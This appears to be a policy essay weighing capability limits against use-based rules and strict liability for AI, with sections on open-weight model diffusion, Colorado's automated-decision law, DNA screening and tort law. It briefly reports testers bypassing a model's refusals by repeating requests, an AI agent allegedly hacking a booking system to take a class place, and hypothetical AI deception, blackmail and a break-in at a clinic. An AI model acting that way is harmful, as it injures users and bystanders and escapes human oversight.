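# Liability and use-based rules as demands of AI advocacy when capabilities spread widely

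## How AI capabilities spread and what each kind of rule controls

Some campaigners for AI regulation want capability limits, which restrict who may train, hold or release a model above some level of ability. Examples include licences, caps on computing power and a pause. Others want rules about use and harm. A use-based rule governs what anyone may do with AI in a given activity, such as lending or medicine, whoever built the model. Liability makes someone pay for damage after it happens. Under negligence, the ordinary standard, the victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm they caused even if they took reasonable care. Campaigners who favour rules about use and harm often also want compulsory insurance and identity checks on AI companies' customers.

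Much of the disagreement between the two camps concerns diffusion, meaning how and how quickly an AI capability spreads from its first developer to many others through cheaper training, copying or open release. Limits on developers are easiest to enforce when there are few of them. Critics of such limits argue that the number will not stay small, and that a rule about harm applies to everyone who causes it, however many there are. Defenders answer that court cases offer little protection against a disaster, or against a culprit nobody can find.

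### From chip to harm

Several parties help make and run an AI system before it can harm anyone. Chip makers sell processors to a developer, which trains a model. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that determine how it behaves. A hosted model is one whose weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API). If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. A deployer uses the model in a product or service, and a user operates it.

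| Stage | Rules that act there | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls, tracking of advanced processors | Can slow the next training run; cannot recall an existing model |
| Training | Licences, compute caps, pauses, compulsory testing | Same as for chips |
| Weights | Security duties, bans or delays on publication | None for that model |
| Hosting | Identity checks, monitoring, cutting off customers | Still cover companies that host the model; miss people who run their own copy |
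| Deployment | Sector rules, compulsory insurance | Unchanged in law |
| User | Criminal law, professional duties | Unchanged in law, though the user may be harder to trace |
| Harm | Negligence, strict liability | Unchanged in law, if the victim can find a defendant who can pay |

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still provides some protection after publication, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks without undoing its training, by repeating the request a few times.

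Hosting remains a point of control, however, because many customers of open-weight models never download them. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants more open releases, describes a market in which large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks run these models for paying customers. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a provider to identify its customers and to watch for or refuse risky ones, could cover all of those companies, but it would miss anyone with enough hardware to run the models themselves.

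Liability is harder to place on the chain than it appears in the table. It arises when harm occurs, but a legislature can make the user, the deployer, the host or the developer pay. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to test more and perhaps to publish less, so a strict enough liability rule also indirectly regulates development.

### Why weights are unlike uranium

Nuclear arms control, the comparison that advocates of capability limits use most readily, had an advantage that AI governance lacks. Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, is scarce and physical. Making it takes large plants, and inspectors can weigh it, seal it and look for its traces. A state that gives some away has less left, whereas a model's weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing without affecting the original. No inspector can show that every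 copy is gone.

AI differs from nuclear technology in how quickly its hardware requirements fall, as well as in how easily it can be copied. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that often only a couple of years separate the point at which a task needs a world-class computing cluster from the point at which it runs on a high-end gaming chip. She compares this to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb, and the level of enrichment, keep dropping. The authorities there can at first monitor the large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they have to monitor anyone who owns a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop this way.

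The distinction matters for policy because perfect security at every laboratory would stop only the copying. Other developers would still reach the same capability later, and for less money, by training their own models. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, since they are physical and hard to make, and the case for limiting who may build AI relies heavily on them.

### Two effects of cheaper compute

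Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the cheapening a simple formal shape. Let i be the money a developer spends on compute, the computing resources used in training. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, h(i), and algorithms convert the operations into performance, p:

p = a(h(i))

Chips improve each year, so a dollar buys more operations (h). Algorithms also improve, so each operation yields more performance (a). The paper cites estimates that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these gains halve the cost of a fixed result about every six and a half months. This is consistent with the paper's example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy,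 which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The formula implies two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that the money needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance. They illustrate both with a large investor in compute, a middling company and an individual, none of whom can at first build a model with some "Capability X". The large investor gets there first, the company follows after another round of improvements, and the individual can afford it last. By then the large investor has moved on to a considerably stronger model.

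Capabilities spread even while the leading developers stay ahead. Their lead may even grow, because the largest developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. The lead shrinks where performance reaches a ceiling. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and after that bigger budgets barely improved the results.

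The basic version of the model assumes that each actor has only the capabilities it can train for itself. That assumption fails when a large developer publishes its weights. The individual in the example can then download Capability X without waiting until they can train it themselves, and needs only the machines to run it. How fast a capability spreads therefore depends at least as much on a handful of companies' decisions about publication as on falling costs.

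### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner distinguishes frontier targets, which are policy aims for the most advanced systems at any given time, from fixed-capability targets, which concern a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The performance effect and rising budgets keep the frontier in few hands, so a government can hope to monitor it, but the access effect works against any attempt to contain a fixed capability. Toner's example is export controls on chips, which are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement but more realistic for reducing the number of players that can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a frontier cluster.

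She argues that terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, and that trying to deny access indefinitely would be invasive and would fail anyway. She prefers to treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which hospitals, utilities and software makers can prepare. She considers the objection that perhaps only the frontier matters, because defenders will have the stronger models, and accepts it in part. But Pilz and colleagues point out that in biotechnology, even a better model may not find the cure for an agent that a weaker model helped to design.

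This argument does not rule out all capability limits. Toner supports modest delays to open release because they lengthen the buffer, and she says explicitly that her case does not extend to frontier targets or to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. That danger falls under misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends that its developer and operator did not intend. If that danger appears first in the largest models, the wide spread of last year's capabilities is not an argument against licensing this year's largest training runs. However, a frontier rule cannot keep control of a capability after the frontier has moved past it.

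### How far behind open models are

Researchers can measure the length of the buffer, at least roughly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. In May 2026 it raised the figure to four months for the period since January.

The newest count, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high on an index that is comparable over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases started out between two and six months behind.

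Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It grew over the following month because a published model's lag increases by a day each day until a better open model replaces it. Lag measured at release is therefore shorter than lag measured today, which probably explains some of the disagreement between published estimates. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The true gap between when a capability first exists and when it is openly released could therefore be longer than any of these figures.

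The gap is wider in hacking, which worries governments more than general ability does. In July 2026, AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was then the leading open-weight model. It did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had been released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the gap at 5.7 months in a study covered by The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

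Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's October 2026 cyber comparison. Barry reports the lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap has not necessarily widened since July, because Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that the six to seven months are counted back from late October, whereas AISI counted the time between release dates.

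The gap may well widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it could reach nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories have made it harder to train a model on the outputs of theirs. An average is also a poor guide to sudden jumps. AISI saw some of the largest gains it has ever recorded in two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its July figure does not predict whether open models will repeat them. A fair estimate for late 2026 is a gap of about three months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking, but next year's gap is very uncertain.

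### One capability against the calendar

Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 illustrate how such a lag affects legislation. If a legislator had read about Opus 4.6's hacking skills on the day of its release and introduced a bill that day, the bill could still have taken years to become law. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties applying later. A quicker legislature might need two years.

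| Date | Months elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 0 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 as a hosted model; the imaginary bill begins |
| June 2026 | 4 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, which matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks |
| February 2027 | 12 | A model of similar ability fits on a consumer graphics card, if past trends hold |
| February 2028 | 24 | A two-year statute takes effect |
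| May 2029 | 39 | A statute at the pace of the AI Act takes effect |

The twelve-month row relies on an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. That finding concerned general ability, and hacking ability may take longer to reach home computers. Even if it took twice as long, it would arrive at about the time the faster statute took effect.

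By the time it took effect, a law restricting who may hold a model at the level of Opus 4.6 would have to reach everyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 or one of its successors. A use-based rule would be just as late and would do nothing about harms in the meantime, but regulators could still apply it to the hospitals and banks it was meant for. Ordinary negligence law needs no new statute. Delay is less of a problem for a law that requires licenses for whatever models are at the frontier at the time and lets a regulator move the threshold. Such a law would miss the 2026 models but apply to those of 2028, and the legislature would have to go through the delay only once.

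Developers can act faster than legislatures, though their steps so far have been small. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

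### What it means for a demand to survive diffusion

Advocates on both sides claim that their demands will hold up as AI spreads, but they often mean different things. One meaning is that a demand still binds someone, so that an identifiable person or company within reach of a court or regulator has to behave differently. Another is that it still reduces harm, which requires that it bind the people whose behaviour decides whether the harm occurs. A third is that a legislature would still pass it and keep it in force.

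How enforceable a rule is often tells us little about how much harm it would prevent. Identity checks at a hosting company still bind that company after a model's weights are public, but they don't stop a criminal from running the model on his own machines. A worldwide ban on publishing the weights of strong hacking models might prevent a great deal of harm, but one country can impose it only on the developers within its reach, and the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. Strict liability for deployers binds every hospital and bank that uses AI, but whether it prevents harm depends on how much of the harm comes from them.

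A demand can succeed politically at the expense of its binding force and scope. The White House framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk is a demand already won, but it is voluntary and, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, reportedly does not cover open models so far.

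## The case for regulating uses instead of development

Supporters of use-based rules accept that AI capabilities spread quickly. They argue that a government that has lost track of who holds a model can still find hospitals, banks, employers and DNA suppliers, and tell them what they may do with AI and what they must check.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a detailed case for regulating how AI is used instead of how it is developed. They defend a view they call AI as Normal Technology, which holds that AI will change the economy slowly because companies have to build products and reorganise work before a new capability has much effect. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted the economic half of this view but rejected the half about risk. He thought the dangers of hacking and biological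 weapons justified "extraordinary" government action, including restrictions on what companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more and how well the likely targets have prepared.

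### Brittle controls and growing restrictions

Kapoor and Narayanan use the word nonproliferation for attempts to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. They consider it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a technical breakthrough made models much cheaper to train, the chokepoint would fail, and a society that had relied on it would have no other defence ready.

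Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the restrictions to grow. Because rivals catch up with the leading laboratories so quickly, a government determined to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to capable hosted ones. It would also need a licensing system with continuing power over releases. The next powerful digital technology would raise the same demands. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of such controls to say in advance where they would stop, for instance whether they would limit the movement of researchers between countries.

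Advocates of use-based rules cite two American precedents. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. In the second case, the federal government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back those controls, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. The encryption example is somewhat favorable to the advocates' case, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that finds security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

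The escalation argument is strongest against rules that target a fixed level of capability, and a licence for frontier models need not expand in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish between limits, regarding an intervention as more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet seen, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By that measure, they find voluntary testing before release fairly mild. They call chip export controls modest but think they do little to keep capabilities from the public.

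Kapoor and Narayanan most want resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main example is the early internet, when worms did billions of dollars of damage and teenagers could bring down large shopping sites. The response was to make software more secure rather than restrict access to computers. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their code automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders have made good use of them, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the damage. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI hacking.

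Much of this programme is public spending, not regulation. Paying experts to attack a hospital's network before criminals do takes a budget but puts no new duty on anyone. The clearest use-based rule in the essay is screening orders for synthetic DNA. AI may give a would-be attacker information, but he still needs materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. A supplier that screens orders can stop him regardless of which model he consulted, or whether he consulted one at all.

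### The hammer comparison

Another argument is that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how they make it. Perault (2025) makes this argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but legislators have seen no need for a separate legal regime on making hammers. The protocols that carry web pages and email also developed without regulatory duties, while websites and users who broke the law remained liable. Perault adds that rules on development do little for a victim of AI fraud, who needs prosecutors trained to build a case. He also thinks such rules would hurt start-ups, which can't afford the dozens of lawyers that a large company could assign to complicated rules.

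Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in this conclusion, since it invests in technology start-ups and rules on development would raise their costs. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but its history is selective, because governments do regulate some products before anyone has misused them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, point out that legal requirements in the drug industry apply to each product. A drug company can't sell a new medicine and rely on the courts to deal with any deaths afterward. Tradition alone can't settle whether AI is more like a hammer or a drug, because that depends on how much damage AI can do before the law responds.

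### How a sector rule works

A sector rule names an activity and makes someone responsible for it. It then sets a test, requires a record and attaches a sanction. Colorado's law on automated decisions and the United States' new policy on synthetic DNA both follow this pattern. The table takes its terms from the law firm guide Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), from National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), and, for DNA, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

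| Part of the rule | Colorado's law on automated decisions | US policy on synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Decisions about a person's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services | Buying synthetic DNA or RNA, or a machine that makes it, while receiving federal life-science funding |
| Responsible party | Whoever uses the tool to decide | The funded buyer, who may use only certified suppliers, and the supplier that wants certification |
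| Test | Did the tool materially influence the decision? | Does the order contain a dangerous sequence, and is the customer legitimate? |
| Record | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Sanction | Fines of up to $20,000 per violation | Loss of federal funding, with up to five years of ineligibility |

Suppose a company in Denver receives 400 applications for a job and uses a language model to rank them. The law covers the ranking because the company uses it to help decide who gets hired. The company must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool, which it can do with a prominent notice on the application page. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask the company to correct wrong personal data and to provide a human review, which it must offer where commercially reasonable.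 The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool.

The company would not automatically escape the law by saying that its manager made the decision and only glanced at the ranking. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that the statute has no general exemption for decisions that a human reviews, and that it applies if the tool's output was more than a trivial factor. The state's draft rules of October 2026 made the company's position harder, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* describes. If a manager saw a score and the decision matched it, the draft presumed that the score had influenced the decision, even if the manager had also interviewed every candidate, and the company would have to prove otherwise. But a manager and a tool can reach the same answer separately, and Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights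 Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some participants at a public hearing wanted the rules to take into account whether the manager relied on the tool.

None of these duties on the employer depends on who built the model. The statute avoids the term "artificial intelligence" and covers technology that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking, prediction or recommendation for such a decision. The Denver company owes the same explanation whether it pays for a hosted model or runs a downloaded Chinese one on its own computers. Developers must also give deployers documentation about the tool's purpose, training data and limits, but Colorado would probably find that duty hard to enforce against a foreign laboratory that only publishes its weights.

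When a laboratory orders synthetic DNA, the supplier's software compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes these steps from inside a company that sells synthetic DNA. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines to print their own DNA. Under the new American policy, these machines must refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, apart from some limited offline use.

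Matching against known dangers has a weakness that AI makes worse. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study came out. Someone still has to keep paying for such fixes and check that suppliers install them.

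### What has happened to these rules so far

The European Union's AI Act contains an especially broad set of use-based rules, which cover what the Act calls high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. The EU has postponed these rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety rules. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the Act.

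Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, but it never took effect. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* reports that industry and even the state's governor soon complained that the law went too far. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with the law that covers the Denver company. The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the deployer's risk-management programme, the annual impact assessment, and the duty to report problems to the state's Attorney General.

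The new law starts on 1 January 2027, but the Attorney General, who is the only person who can bring a case under it, may not be able to enforce it that day. Elon Musk's company xAI sued him in April 2026 over the old law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. xAI and the Attorney General then agreed to an order under which he will not enforce the old law or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on a request for an injunction, which xAI may choose not to make. Colorado adopted its detailed rules in November, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make the request.

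Companies are still preparing for the new rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* notes that the adopted rules cover decisions about existing loans. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January, although Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects many systems to fall outside them. Older discrimination law still applies, so a rejected applicant in Colorado can sue under it, and the new statute confirms that both the developer and the deployer can be liable.

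DNA screening has taken even longer. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace it to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus. By the mid-2000s, private bodies had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. The White House tied federal research money to screening in April 2024 (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), and an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027. It has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test the screening software, whereas the old framework trusted suppliers to vouch for themselves.

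The policy still applies only to people and institutions that take federal money, so a supplier whose customers are all private has no duty to screen. Bills before Congress would close the gap. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes one from Senator Tom Cotton that would have the Commerce Department require every provider of synthetic genes to screen both orders and customers. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

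This history is awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan, who list better screening among the things a government could do now. Screening has existed for about twenty years and hardly anyone in the industry opposes it, yet the United States has only just begun to enforce it for part of the market. Open models, by comparison, catch up within months. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislators, agencies and companies to act together, and that the federal government is poor at this. They conclude that governing needs to improve. An advocate of capability limits could use the same facts to argue that slow defences make every month of delay more valuable. Both could be right, though a delay of a few months helps only if somebody uses it to build the defences.

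### Whether use rules cost more than rules on developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the common assumption that use-based rules are lighter than rules on development. They count only five to ten American companies that build frontier models, whereas a rule on uses can reach nearly every business in the country. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write a risk-management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care.

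The bill defined a decision so broadly that it covered small choices leading up to the final one. An employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or to ask a chatbot for help drafting the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that some companies would have avoided AI altogether and that others would have left every decision about it to senior management. Either response would limit AI's benefits, because a general-purpose technology brings most of its benefits when people throughout the economy experiment with it. Developers would also lose customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore prefer rules that apply to large AI developers as companies.

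Colorado's second attempt partly answers them. It excludes tools that only draft, summarise or organise text, and Mondaq lists advertising tools among the uses it leaves out, so neither of the Texas examples would count. A legislature can evidently write a much narrower use-based rule. But in narrowing its law, Colorado also stopped requiring anyone to check whether a tool rejects one group more often than another, although a rejected applicant will now learn more about his own case.

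Compliance still costs money, and the new law has no exemption for small businesses. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The Chamber wants lighter rules, but the missing estimate is a real gap because it leaves the debate about cost to rely largely on examples.

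Comparing the costs of rules also makes sense only when they address the same harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the dangers of the most advanced systems and explicitly exclude narrow tools, such as those for processing insurance claims. Licensing frontier developers would not help an applicant whom a cheap tool has ranked unfairly. Anyone campaigning against unfair decisions needs a rule that covers those decisions, even if it is expensive.

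### Criminals and the suppliers they need

Critics say that use-based rules bind only the people who were never going to cause the worst harm, because a criminal will not post a notice that he uses AI. This objection is weak against Colorado's law, since the companies that cause harm by using unfair hiring tools are ordinary businesses that a regulator can easily find. It is much stronger against rules meant to prevent deliberate attacks.

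Supporters can correctly reply that criminals would ignore a ban on downloading a model just as readily, but this shows only that both kinds of rule have the problem. A better answer is to put the duty on someone the criminal can't avoid. The DNA policy doesn't need the attacker's cooperation because it binds the supplier, which can be located and could lose federally funded customers if it doesn't comply.

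The answer fails if the attacker can get around the supplier. Gammack warns that providers who skip screening may win the orders that careful ones turn away. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the new policy, describes more gaps. In it, Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that the policy covers only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover the benchtop machines already in use. It also doesn't cover other ways of altering a pathogen's DNA.

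Screening can help even if it is incomplete. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. By 2030 they want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which providers are lax. That secrecy is very important, because if attackers knew which fifth of the companies didn't screen, screening by the rest would do little. Foreign suppliers may start screening for commercial reasons. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that if the United States makes screening a condition of selling there, much of the world may adopt it without a treaty.

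### Harms with no regulated step

Use-based rules work better for DNA than for hacking because a dangerous DNA order usually has to pass through a company. A hacker with an open-weight model and his own hardware can search for security flaws and attack a network without buying anything that a supplier could screen. A rule can require hospitals and banks to secure their systems, but this puts the duty on the likely victims, and a small clinic may lack the money or staff to comply. Similarly, no company checks the request when someone uses a downloaded model at home to commit identity fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse. Both are already crimes, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, but the police can usually act only afterwards.

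Some harms begin before anyone uses a model in a regulated activity. A foreign government might steal a developer's algorithmic secrets, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Misalignment can also arise before use. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive would come from training, and that users could hardly detect it, let alone correct it. If an AI system blackmailed or defrauded its own user, a rule about how people may use AI would put the duty on the victim.

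Legislators also have to name an activity before they can regulate it, and general-purpose models may create activities nobody has thought of yet. Kapoor and Narayanan's defences handle unforeseen activities better than sector rules do, because a well-secured power grid is harder for both people and misaligned systems to attack. But their essay is about misuse by people and offers no way to stop a dangerous system while it is still in the laboratory that trained it.

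## The case for strict liability

Unlike a sector rule, a lawsuit can address a harm that nobody foresaw. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent, a program that uses websites and accounts on his behalf, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone who already had a place. No sector rule covers fitness classes, but the person who lost the place could still sue. Winning would be harder, because under ordinary law they might have to prove a lot about how a company built and tested its agent.

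### What a claimant has to prove today

In a hypothetical case with higher stakes, a travel agency's AI agent breaks into a clinic's computer system while looking for a vaccination appointment for a client. It scrambles the records, and a patient then gets a drug she is allergic to and spends a month in hospital. She has never used the agent and has no contract with the agency or with the developer of the model behind it.

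If she sues the developer for negligence, she has to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. Breach is usually the hardest to prove. She has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer left out and that would have prevented the break-in, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. Courts don't generally accept "you should not have built it" as such a precaution. The industry also has few settled safety practices that a court could use as a standard. But her task isn't hopeless. Anat Lior, a law professor whom Axios interviewed, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself without examining the software.

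The patient could also claim that the agent was a defective product. Under product liability, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) defines it, a commercial seller is strictly liable for injuries from foreseeable uses of a product, but only if its manufacture, its design or the information supplied with it was defective. With software, the argument is mostly about design, where liability is less strict than the name suggests. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on entity-based regulation, explains in his Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that since 1998 the most influential guidance for American judges has been to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless. AI systems can also change after release, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out, so it may be unclear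 which version the court should judge.

American law has a harsher rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Anyone who engages in an unusual activity that remains very risky even with reasonable care must pay for the foreseeable harm it causes.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The defendant owed a duty of care | The defendant sold a product | The activity is unusual and very risky despite care |
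| What went wrong | A missing precaution | A defect in manufacture, design or information | No proof needed |
| Causation | The missing precaution caused the harm | The defect caused the harm | The activity's special danger caused the harm |
| Damage | Claimant must prove it | Claimant must prove it | Claimant must prove it |

Under the kind of strict liability that applies to dynamite, the patient therefore doesn't have to argue about how the developer behaved. She still has to prove who caused the harm. If no one can tell from the clinic's logs whose agent broke in, she loses under every column of the table.

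She would also need a judge to put AI in the same category as dynamite. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The claim gets even harder to win as AI spreads, because the doctrine covers unusual activities, and an activity that thousands of companies carry on is no longer unusual. A judge might accept that training a frontier model qualifies, but probably not that modifying a downloaded model on office computers does. A legislature can solve this by passing a statute that declares the activity abnormally dangerous, as several campaigners want.

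### Weil's framework

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes using liability to help prevent AI disasters in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tort law lets people sue over harms other than broken contracts. Weil points out that an AI company and its customer can agree on a price that ignores the danger to everyone else. If the company had to pay for harm to outsiders, it would have a reason to take that danger into account, just as a driver who pays for accidents has a reason to slow down.

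Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, with strict liability for the damage. It compares this to the rules for keeping wild animals and using explosives. If several companies contributed to the harm, such as one that trained the model, one that modified it and one that sold it, the claimant could potentially sue all of them. In most American states, the claimant could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company could then recover part of it from the others.

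Weil worries most that nobody can collect damages for the worst harms, and strict liability alone doesn't solve that problem. If an AI system killed a million people, the award would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Once a possible accident is big enough to ruin the company, one ten times bigger would cost it no more. After human extinction, there would be no court. So even a company that expected to pay every award it could afford would take too much risk.

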